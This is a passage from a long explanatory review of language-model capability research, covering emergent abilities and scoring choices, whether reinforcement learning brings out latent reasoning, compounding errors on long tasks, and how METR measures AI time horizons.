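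They trained two series of models from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. The smallest had success rates of around one in 100,000, and these rose steadily with size. The researchers expected the success rate P to follow

P = exp(−c / N^α)

where N is the number of parameters and c and α are constants fitted to the data. This is *p*^L again, with the loss on each token falling as a power of N and the length of the answer absorbed into c. It implies that ln(−ln P) plotted against ln N is a straight line, which researchers can extend to a larger model. One of the tasks that fitted the line was naming a film from a string of emoji, a standard example of an emergent ability.

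Hu and colleagues used the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict how often the largest model would write a working program on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. They predicted 5.987 percent, and the model achieved 5.990 percent. This was the best of their four predictions. The others were off by about 3 percent on the same test in the second series, 2 percent on questions about dates and 19 percent on the emoji films. The model they predicted was also only 1.6 times as large as the biggest one they had fitted. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports predictions across a larger gap in scale, using school mathematics problems and models with up to 12 billion parameters. The fitted constants in that study stabilized once the data included models trained with about a hundredth of the target model's computation.

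Repeated sampling doesn't help with multiple-choice tests, because lucky guesses hide the rare real successes. Hu and colleagues also found limits on eight tasks in which the model had to pick up a deliberately odd pattern from examples in the prompt. On three tasks, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. On the other five, success rates rose smoothly but faster and faster relative to the formula. The researchers could fit a curve to this rise afterwards, but they did not claim they could predict it.

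Long answers can make gains on a strict score look sudden, but this simple account of jumps cannot explain why progress accelerated on the five tasks. Hu and colleagues also proved that if each step follows the formula at its own speed, combining the steps slows growth relative to the formula. The easy steps raise the overall success rate early on, and then the hardest step limits it.

### Whether the strict score is the right one

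In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replied to the critics that people who ask for 15 + 23 want 38, and that giving partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary and unhelpful. He accepted that a smooth measure would be very significant if researchers could use it to predict the strict score, but he had seen no substantial evidence that they could. The programming forecast by Hu and colleagues is evidence of that general kind, although it covers small models and relies mainly on rare successes under the strict score itself.

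*Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on the computer-science blog Windows on Theory, compares the dispute to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height she can jump grows steadily with training, but her chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Measuring her jumps shows no sudden change in her physical ability, but she still couldn't clear the hurdle a month ago. The post adds that reasoning tasks often require getting many steps right in a row. For many real tasks, nobody knows how to split the work into steps whose success rates could be measured, especially before anyone has solved the task. The formula *p*^*L*, which gives the chance of getting all *L* steps right when each succeeds independently with probability *p*, is of little use to a forecaster who knows neither number.

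Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best score arguably depends on human preferences, and that nothing in their paper shows that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Schaeffer was less cautious when he talked to Stanford HAI, his university's institute for human-centred AI, which quotes him as blaming the mirage of emergent abilities solely on "the programmers' choice of metric". The paper supports its own narrower claim better than this one.

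Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) later found, in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, that a score that gives partial credit doesn't always make progress predictable. They examined five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, starting with the log-probability that a model gives the correct answer among all possible continuations. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, this measure rose closely in line with training computation for about 90 percent of the questions. When they compared the correct answer only with the other listed options, the share dropped to 40 percent, and switching to the Brier score did not restore it. The share dropped because the result now also depended on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a small model, asked for the capital of Australia, gives "Canberra" a probability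 of 2 percent and "Sydney" 1 percent, and a larger model gives them 4 and 5 percent. The correct answer has become twice as likely, but the larger model gets the question wrong. Predicting the score therefore requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong answers too.

### Jumps that survive a gentler score

The jumps that Wei and his co-authors saw under partial credit are not decisive, because partial credit doesn't guarantee a smooth measure. BLEU, a common score for translations, compares runs of up to four words with a reference translation and multiplies the results, so a perfectly correct three-word translation can score zero. Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations that BLEU drops sharply when the error rate per token rises only slightly. Berti and colleagues list a leap in BLEU on French-to-English translation as evidence for emergence, but that leap could have the same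 cause as a leap in exact match.

This explanation doesn't work for the transcription of words into the International Phonetic Alphabet, where Wei found a large kink in the loss itself. Other researchers have found sharp changes in other continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on MMLU and a similar Chinese test began to rise sharply at a particular training loss, whether measured by accuracy, the Brier score or the probability of the correct choice. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes sharp rises in the probability of the correct token, both during training and across model sizes. Berti and colleagues also cite work by Gu and others, who mixed invented biographies into web text. The models memorised almost none of the facts below a certain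 model size or a certain share of biographies, and the transition was visible in the loss.

Luck in training may also decide whether a model succeeds or fails at sizes near a jump. Most published curves rest on a single training run at each size, because large models are too expensive to train repeatedly. Researchers trained at least 200 small models at each size for *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), varying only the random starting conditions. The tasks included adding numbers longer than those in the training examples. Near the size where the ability appeared, the models split into a group that mostly failed and a group that mostly succeeded. The split remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token in the answer. Berti and colleagues recount that the share of successful models rose smoothly with size. A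 developer who trains one model per size could therefore see a real jump in performance even though the odds of success had changed only gradually.

In another study that Berti and colleagues review, Sun and Wang looked at thousands of models on a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. This is good evidence that abilities don't appear at the same size in all models, but weaker evidence about individual model families, because the combined curve would be gradual if each family's scores jumped at a different size.

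### What the objection changes

The objection most weakens claims that an ability appeared *suddenly*. A jump in exact match or multiple-choice accuracy alone doesn't show that anything in the model changed abruptly, and most of the cases on the original list rest on those two scores. A claim of suddenness now needs a continuous measure, a test large enough to register rare successes and, ideally, several training runs. A few claims use a continuous measure, and the experiments with many small models also include several training runs.

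The case that new abilities are *unforeseen* is weaker than it was, but it still has some support. A model that scores zero on a short test can still succeed at a low rate that researchers can measure and extrapolate, as Hu and colleagues did. They also found tasks where this method failed, and later work on multiple-choice tests shows that a model's score may remain uncertain even when researchers know how its confidence in the right answer is growing.

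No scoring method can show whether a larger model works in a new way internally. A model could switch from memorised sums to a general method while its accuracy per token rose evenly, or its score could rise steeply while it used the same method throughout. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, whose argument Berti and colleagues adopt, would call an ability emergent only if researchers could identify a new internal mechanism that explains it.

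Abilities can still become newly useful, and the formula shows how quickly. If each token is right 80 percent of the time, someone who needs five-token answers to be entirely right would have to throw away about two thirds of them. At 95 percent, fewer than a quarter would be wrong, and checking all the answers might well take less time than doing the work by hand.

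## The case that later training and prompting bring out what is already there

A model may fail a test because it lacks an ability, or because neither the prompt nor its training so far gets it to use an ability it has. Some researchers think the second explanation accounts for most abilities that seem new, because the models already acquired them in pretraining. This argument concerns growth in the models, mainly through what developers do to them after pretraining, and the experiments do not involve public use.

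### Abilities that vanish without examples

The emergence survey by Wei and colleagues plotted performance on eight few-shot tasks, in which the prompt includes a few examples of the task. Researchers call learning from such examples in-context learning. In 2023 Lu and colleagues asked whether this skill might account for all eight results, in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* According to Berti and colleagues, Lu's team ran 22 tasks on models from four families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) and tried to separate the effects of examples, instruction tuning and chain of thought. Instruction tuning needs its own control because it helps a model even when the prompt contains no examples.

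Without examples, the models did only marginally better than guessing on all but two tasks. One tested knowledge of Hinduism, which takes memory, and the other tested the grammar of nonsense words, which takes command of language more than reasoning. Lu and colleagues concluded that the reasoning abilities on the list depend on in-context learning, and that instruction tuning raises scores without producing genuine reasoning.

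If Lu and colleagues are right, the list of new abilities is much shorter than it looked, but it still includes in-context learning. That ability improved with size, since the largest GPT-3 gained more from examples than the smaller versions did. Berti and colleagues object that later models are so good that the finding may be out of date, and cite Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 96.4 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This objection is weak, because newer models have also had far more later training, one of the effects Lu and colleagues were trying to exclude.

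### One sentence in the prompt

Even without examples, some prompts work better than others. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, put the sentence "Let's think step by step" where the answer would begin. The model continued with reasoning, which the researchers then fed back to it with a request for the final answer. They used the same sentence for every kind of problem. The table shows some of their results for a version of InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-tuned GPT-3.

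| Test | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems with several steps (MultiArith) | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 0.2% | 57.6% |
| Whether a coin is still heads up after four possible flips | 12.8% | 91.4% |
| Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | 68.8% | 64.6% |

Part of the gain on the coin question came from the answer format, though most of the rest looks like reasoning. The question has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50 percent. The model scored only 12.8 percent without the sentence, probably because it often failed to give a usable answer. When the researchers asked for the answer in slightly different words, the same model scored 53.8 percent without the sentence and 87.8 percent with it.

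Kojima and colleagues also tried the sentence, without examples, on Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, which had not been instruction-tuned. Its score rose from 25.5 to 66.1 percent on MultiArith and from 12.5 to 43.0 percent on GSM8K. The conclusion that reasoning depends on examples is therefore too strong, at least for arithmetic and for a model larger than any that Lu and colleagues tested.

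The sentence cannot have taught the model arithmetic, because the parameters stayed the same. It helped because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. A model that writes out its steps can therefore use earlier results, much as a person can multiply two three-digit numbers on paper but not in their head. The ability was latent in the sense that the model already had it whenever it wrote out its steps. Size still mattered, because a prompt can only bring out abilities that pretraining supplied, and the emergence survey had found that chain of thought helped only in large models.

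### How reinforcement learning trains a model to reason

Since about 2024, developers have relied less on clever prompts and more on training models to reason at length without being asked. They start with a base model, which has only been pretrained, or a model with some instruction tuning, and train it with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

The model writes a group of attempts at each problem, for instance eight. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right (or, for programming problems, if the code passes a set of tests) and 0 otherwise. In GRPO, a common algorithm, an attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes the tokens in an attempt more likely if its score is positive and less likely if it is negative.

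If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25, and each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so all the scores are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will get all eight wrong 99 percent of the time.

In reinforcement learning, nobody shows the model a solution, so it can learn only from what it already produces occasionally. This is the main theoretical reason to expect such training to bring out abilities rather than create them. The argument is not conclusive, because the model changes as it trains. Solutions that were too rare to learn from at the start may become common enough to reinforce after a thousand rounds.

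### When the base model catches up

One direct test for new abilities is whether the trained model solves problems that its base model never solves. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test on open-weight models from the Qwen2.5 and LLaMA families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. They gave each model many attempts at each problem and measured pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts.

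On the first attempt, the trained models did better than the base models in every comparison. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained counterpart at 128 attempts. As one model was trained, the share of training problems it solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts steadily fell.

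Both can happen at once. For example, suppose a base model solves one problem in 10 percent of its attempts and another in 2 percent, and training raises the first success rate to 90 percent but lowers the second to zero.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6% | 96% |
| Trained model | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far better for someone who wants one answer, but it hasn't learned to solve any problem that the base model couldn't. Yue and colleagues think that reinforcement learning, roughly speaking, concentrates the model's output on some of the solutions it could already find and makes the rest less likely, an effect also called sharpening.

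A base model might also get a right answer by luck after enough attempts, so the researchers read its reasoning by hand. Among the hardest GSM8K questions that the base model had solved at all, 24 of 25 had at least one attempt with valid reasoning. On the much harder 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), five of six did, and a seventh was too unclear to judge. These samples are small, but the programming results support the same conclusion, because a wrong program rarely passes a full set of tests by accident and the base models caught up there too.

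They also found that the base model assigns the trained model's answers as high a probability as its own more typical answers. This evidence is thin, since it covers two problems with 16 answers each.

Distillation, in which a smaller model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, gave a different result. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model stayed well above its base model at every number of attempts. A model can therefore gain abilities after pretraining, and pass@k can detect the gain, so the absence of a gain after reinforcement learning is more informative.

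The training runs in these comparisons were small by the standards of the leading companies, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would beat the base model. Mingjie Liu and colleagues argue in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes the same claim about reinforcement learning with a curriculum. The crossover is good evidence about a training recipe common in 2025, but weaker evidence about what reinforcement learning can do in principle.

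### What changes in the trained model's answers

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and tested it on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Training raised pass@1 from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. With 256 attempts per problem, however, the base and trained models scored about the same, at 61.6 and 61.4 percent. The pattern found in 2025 therefore also appeared in a newer model.

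They then let the base model write the answers but replaced its next token with the trained model's whenever the two models' first choices differed. This affected about 4 percent of tokens and recovered 90.5 percent of the improvement. Because the answers averaged over 6,000 tokens, that meant about 250 replacements per answer, many more than the "few decisions" in the paper's subtitle. Each replacement also changed what the base model wrote next. The result shows that the base model can carry out most of a good solution, but not that it could have found the solution by itself.

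The trained model nearly always opened with the word "Alright", and just making the base model do the same recovered 35 percent of the improvement. The trained model also wrote "Wait" about six times per answer, often before checking its work. But when the researchers made the base model write "Wait" according to a fixed rule, its score fell to 4.5 percent, so pausing to check helps only at the right point in an answer.

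Another of their tests counts against a literal reading of "sharpening". If training only made the base model's most likely answers more likely, the same effect could be had without training by sampling whole answers in proportion to the fourth power of their probability. An answer twice as likely as another would then come up 16 times as often. On a mathematics benchmark easier than AIME, this sampling raised the base model's score from 71.1 to 73.5 percent, while the trained model scored 84.4 percent. On AIME it brought no consistent gain. The test isn't conclusive, because the sampling method had other problems, including more answers that got stuck repeating themselves. But training does seem to add some information, beyond what the base model's probabilities contain, about which plausible next step is right.

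In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which methods a small model knew beforehand. They used arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 10, with meaningless labels in place of the digits. In some problems the model had to apply a series of operations to a number, which suits working forward. In others it had to recover the starting number from the result, which suits working backward.

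In one experiment, researchers taught one model only to work forward, another only to work backward, and a third to do both, using problems with two to five steps. All three got about 80 percent right. The third did no better than the others because it picked a method at random. During reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine steps, the forward-only model levelled off at about 60 percent and the backward-only model at about 50, while the model that knew both methods reached at least 95 percent by learning which one to use. Neither single-method model invented the method it lacked.

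The third model's improvement was large and useful, and came almost entirely from choosing well between methods it already had. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also saw models get better at carrying out a method, provided the training problems were harder than the earlier ones. Their model had only 1.5 billion parameters and the task was artificial, so a larger model with more varied training might still discover new methods. But the experiment does show that a large gain from reinforcement learning doesn't prove that a model has learned a new method.

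### Learning to combine skills

The best evidence on the other side also comes from an artificial task. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that reinforcement learning teaches new skills by combining old ones. They invented a set of functions for the experiment, so the model could not have seen them in pretraining. The functions transform strings of letters, for example by reversing or repeating them, and have uninformative names such as "func_16".

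A blog post that shares the paper's title, *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), describes an early version of the training. The model first learned each function separately, with its definition shown. The researchers then hid the definitions and asked the model to apply one function to the output of another. Reinforcement learning on single functions did not teach the model to combine them. Once the training included some problems that combined two functions, the model also improved sharply on much longer chains. Ordinary next-token training on the model's own correct answers to the same problems did not have this effect.

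The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model had learned Countdown's basic operations but had never used reinforcement learning to practise combining them. A model that had practised combining string functions did much better on the puzzle than one that had not.

Measured by pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one on single functions after enough attempts, as in the work of Yue and colleagues. But on chains of three or more functions, the trained model kept a clear lead even at high k. This difference may explain the earlier results. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the base model catches up only on tasks where it already does reasonably well.

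Fewer slips alone probably do not explain the lead on long chains. If slips were a model's only problem and it got each function right nine times in ten, it would get three in a row right 73 percent of the time, and a handful of attempts would nearly always be enough. If hundreds of attempts do not close the gap, the base model never or almost never manages to chain the functions.

Several later experiments also found that the training must include combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the answer to the first became part of the second. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs scored 69.4 percent on chains of three problems, compared with 40.3 percent after ordinary reinforcement learning. A 30-billion-parameter model rose from 58.5 to 78.4 percent. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found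 that models trained on Countdown could solve larger puzzles whose solutions had shapes absent from the training data, though some shapes remained difficult.

Training on separate skills does much less. In *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics tests, models often scored above 69 percent on each of two skills after reinforcement learning but still mostly failed on problems that needed both. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings when a problem required a new solution strategy. These results fit Krishnamurthy and colleagues' findings about missing methods and Yuan and colleagues' own result for training on single functions.

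Reinforcement learning can also fail to teach a model to combine skills when its attempts earn no reward. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that a model trained only with reinforcement learning scored below 3 percent on chains of four string functions. After a warm-up in which the model trained on worked combinations, it scored about 40 percent, and reinforcement learning raised that to about 50. On an easier set of functions, it scored 48 percent after the warm-up and 61 percent after reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement came from the warm-up, and reinforcement learning added to it once there were successes to reinforce.

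The two camps disagree more about what to call these results than about the results themselves. Krishnamurthy and colleagues class chaining as an improvement in a method the model already has, while Yuan and colleagues call it a new skill. A student who can add, multiply and divide uses only those operations when she learns to calculate a weighted average, but most teachers would say she has learned something. By that standard, Yuan and colleagues have shown a new ability. It is a modest one, built from parts the researchers had put in place beforehand, and no one in these experiments has shown a model inventing the parts.

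### Whether "latent" can be tested

The claim that an ability was already in the base model is nearly impossible to refute if taken literally. A language model gives every token some probability, so every solution has some chance of appearing. Even a program that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 150,000 would eventually write any given solution of 100 tokens, though its chance on each attempt would be about one in 10^518. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, a number of attempts that is practical to run.

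A limit on the number of attempts makes the claim testable, but the result depends on the limit. Zhang and colleagues' models scored the same at 256 attempts, but at 64 the trained model was still more than eight points ahead. The sampling settings also affect the result. Both teams used a common rule that discards the least likely tokens at each step, so a solution that needs one of those tokens can never appear, however many attempts are allowed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a finite number of attempts cannot reveal everything a model can generate.

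Lucky guesses are a bigger problem on some tests than on others. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random would get 23 percent of problems right within 256 attempts. Models do not guess at random, but a pass@256 score based only on final answers probably includes some lucky guesses. These are less of a problem on programming tests and formal proofs, or when someone has read the reasoning behind the answers.

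Asking how much help the model needs may be more informative. "Let's think step by step" works on thousands of different problems and contains no information about any of them, so an ability that appears in response to it was latent in any reasonable sense. The same is true of "Alright". The 250 replacements in an AIME answer do add information, because they come from a second model that has learned something about which steps lead to right answers. A stronger model's written solutions add even more. Describing all of these as bringing out what was already there hides how much came from outside the model.

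The made-up string functions avoid much of this difficulty because the researchers know exactly what the model learned and when. A stricter version of the experiment would also try to get the base model to chain functions through prompting alone, for example by telling it to work out the inner function first and write down the result. If the base model then succeeded on long chains, the trained model's lead would count as elicitation. If it still failed after hundreds of attempts with the best prompts anyone could find, it would no longer be useful to call the ability latent.

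## The case that errors pile up on long tasks, and the reply from reliability

A model can have every skill a task requires and still fail, because it has to use those skills correctly many times in a row. Some sceptics expect this to keep chatbots fluent but unreliable, however large they become. Their opponents reply that as models make fewer errors per step, they can complete much longer tasks. Both arguments concern the growth of the models, not of their public use.

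### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, put the sceptical case into a formula in talks he gave in 2023. Suppose each token a language model writes has a chance *e* of taking the answer somewhere from which no correct answer can follow. As with exact match, if these chances are independent, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability

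(1 − *e*)^n

With an error rate of 1 percent per token, a 100-token answer has a 37 percent chance of being free of errors, and a 500-token answer has less than a 1 percent chance. LeCun concluded that better training could lower the error rate, but longer answers would still be less likely to be correct, so researchers would need a different design.

The formula assumes that errors can't be corrected, which is false for most text. A writer can correct a mistake in the next sentence, and models trained to reason at length often do so. Many tokens also have several acceptable alternatives, so an odd choice of word doesn't necessarily ruin the answer.

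LeCun makes a broader version of the argument in *Learning Abstractions*, his conversation with Manyika (2026). He says an intelligent system solves a new problem by search, with one component proposing solutions and another checking them, whereas a pure language model just writes out an answer. Some newer systems generate many answers and select the best, but he considers this a very primitive form of search and thinks the search should run over abstract representations instead of words. This version is harder to refute with a formula. It also implies that a system able to check its own work can avoid the simple decay.

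### Multiplication and puzzles

Dziri and colleagues looked for this kind of failure in *Faith and Fate* (2023), using multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation exercise. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59 percent of the time and two four-digit numbers almost never. Further training made GPT-3 nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on, but it still failed on larger ones. Correct answers were more common when the intermediate calculations had appeared in the training data. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching familiar pieces of a calculation rather than following a general procedure. They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the probability of failure approaches 1 exponentially as problems grow.

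Their scores are out of date because they predate models trained to reason at length, but the distinction between having the pieces and combining them is still useful. Steele and Katz (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models*, had small models combine facts scattered across several documents. Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) found 82 percent of the relevant facts but solved only 20 percent of the problems. If its only weakness had been missing facts, it should have solved about 45 percent of the problems that needed four facts, and more of the easier ones. The newer Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) found 92 percent of the facts and solved 80 percent of the problems. These figures are rough, with 15 problems per model, but they suggest that combining facts was a separate weakness and that a better-trained model could largely overcome it without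 being larger.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, so seven disks need 127 moves and ten need 1,023. On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on harder puzzles, but beyond a certain difficulty both kinds scored zero.

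Compounding errors alone could produce much of that collapse. A model that got 99 percent of its moves right would solve the seven-disk puzzle 28 percent of the time and the ten-disk puzzle about once in 30,000 attempts, with no change in how it reasoned. Two other results are harder to explain this way. Near the point of collapse, the models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles got harder, although they had room for more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could also make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after about four in a river-crossing puzzle with a much shorter solution. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of difficulty when one puzzle is more familiar than another.

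The study had a serious design flaw. Its river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of travellers had no solution because the boat was too small, and models scored zero on them. Alex Lawsen pointed this out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply he wrote partly as a joke. He also objected to making models list every move, since they could run out of space and could often write a short program that solved the Tower of Hanoi instead.

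*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) then repeated some of the tests. When the river crossings were all solvable, models succeeded even with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still struggled at around eight disks even when they could work in stages, so the space limit was not the whole explanation. The original result now shows only that models are weak at carrying out a long procedure by hand. That weakness matters less when a chatbot can write and run a program instead, but many long tasks can't be done that way.

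### Why small gains in reliability go a long way

The reply to the sceptics starts from their own formula. If *p* is the chance that each step is right (LeCun's 1 − *e*), setting *p*^n to one half gives the number of steps a model completes half the time:

n = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

| Chance that each step is right | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
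| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When errors are rare, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time is roughly 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, so cutting errors to a tenth makes that length ten times as long. An improvement from 99 to 99.9 percent would look negligible on a test of single steps. But the chance of completing 200 steps correctly would rise from 13 to 82 percent, so the ability becomes useful without any sudden change in the model.

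This reply works only if the error rate keeps falling by large factors. If a tenfold increase in computation cut the error rate by only 11 percent, as it did the removable loss in the earlier example, the model could complete tasks just 12 percent longer. The formula alone is therefore not enough to predict whether long tasks will soon be within reach. That also requires measuring how quickly reliability improves.

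Sinha and colleagues tried to do this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), with a task that required no planning. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number, then repeatedly named some of the words and asked it to add their numbers to a running total. Larger models kept the total correct for many more rounds, even when smaller ones were almost perfect on a single round. Among the reasoning models, GPT-5 carried out more than 1,000 steps in one reply, while Claude 4 Sonnet carried out 432. This is good evidence that models with similar scores on short tasks can differ greatly in how long a task they can complete, though keeping a running total is far simpler than most long jobs.

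### When errors are not independent

The same experiment also gave the sceptics some support, because the models' accuracy per step fell as the task went on. The growing length of the text was not the only cause. When Sinha and colleagues planted errors in the record of earlier rounds, the models made more errors in later ones. A model trained to continue text may continue a record full of mistakes with further mistakes. When accuracy per step falls in this way, the success rate drops faster than *p*^n predicts. Making the models larger did not remove the effect, but training them to reason before answering largely did.

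A model that corrects its errors can complete longer tasks. Suppose a model makes an error in 1 percent of steps but detects and repairs nine out of ten of them. Only 0.1 percent of steps then leave a lasting error, and the length of task it has a 50 percent chance of completing rises from 69 steps to 693. A model that made a tenth as many errors but never checked its work would do equally well. Models can therefore improve on long tasks by checking their work better as well as by making fewer errors. In programming, for example, a model can run its code, read the error message and try again.

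The calculation assumes that errors are noticed, and that repairing them takes little effort and introduces no new ones. A failed test reveals an error within seconds, but a badly chosen research question may look fine for months. Some errors, such as deleting the only copy of a file, can't be repaired.

### How METR measures the length of tasks

The best-known data on this question come from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50 percent. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, regardless of how long the model itself needs.

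METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to do them. It uses the average time of their successful attempts as the length of each task. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits an S-shaped curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the human time for a task, b determines how steeply success falls with length, and h is the 50 percent horizon, because P is one half when t equals h. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives a series of METR's estimates:

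| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It attributed the progress to better logical reasoning, better tool use, and greater reliability and self-awareness in carrying out tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, with more tasks and new testing software. The new version lowered the estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89.

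Because growth compounds, even this small revision makes a large difference over a year. Doubling every 109 days multiplies the horizon by about 10 in a year, and doubling every 89 days multiplies it by about 17. Either rate is hard to reconcile with the view that errors must limit language models to short tasks, at least for the kind of work METR tests.

### The gap between 50 and 80 percent

Few people would hand over a job with a 50 percent chance of failure unless checking the result was easy. METR therefore also reports an 80 percent horizon, which was about five times shorter than the 50 percent horizon in the original study and grew at a similar rate. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, had a 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80 percent horizon of 4 hours, the latter according to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

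Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple explanation for such gaps in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). If a model has the same chance of a fatal error in every minute that a task would take a human, its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, the half-life, as in radioactive decay. This is *p*^n with minutes in place of steps. The 80 percent horizon is then about a third of the half-life, and the 99 percent horizon about a seventieth. A model with a half-life of 16 hours would therefore succeed 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes or less.

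METR's fivefold gap is larger than the threefold gap in Ord's model. Success also declines more gradually on the longest tasks than a constant hazard predicts. AI models recovering from their mistakes could explain some of this, but mixing tasks of unequal difficulty would produce the same pattern, because the easier tasks keep the average up at every length. Ord noted that people's success rates fell more slowly than his model predicts, possibly because people are better at recovering from mistakes.

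The 80 percent figures also depend partly on how models perform on very long tasks. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) explains that its curve has only two adjustable numbers and cannot fit the top and bottom of the success range separately. A model that improves on very long tasks can therefore get a lower 80 percent horizon without doing any worse on short ones. METR reports no 99 percent horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks and almost flawless scoring, since one faulty task in a hundred would lower a perfect model's score to 99 percent.

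### Why the latest figures are uncertain

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model can do and tasks it cannot. METR (2026) noted in a progress report that most of the original tasks took contractors eight hours or less. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest tasks in the set. Its estimated horizon of 12 hours had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and Lee quotes David Rein of METR calling the measurement "extremely noisy". METR treats values above 16 hours as unreliable with that set of tasks, and in June it described its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust.

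Because there are few long tasks, the results are also sensitive to what companies train for. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models of the time, so solving one or two more would noticeably raise a model's horizon. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning exercises, which OpenAI had openly targeted in training its programming models. A company could therefore raise its models' horizons considerably without intending to game the measure, and without a matching improvement on other kinds of tasks.

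The human times add further uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that systematic errors in these times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. This makes sense because if every task took twice as long as recorded, every horizon would double and the rate of growth would stay the same. A bias that grows with task length, however, could make the trend itself wrong. This could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, for example, and METR has not published enough data to test this.

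### What human time can and cannot measure

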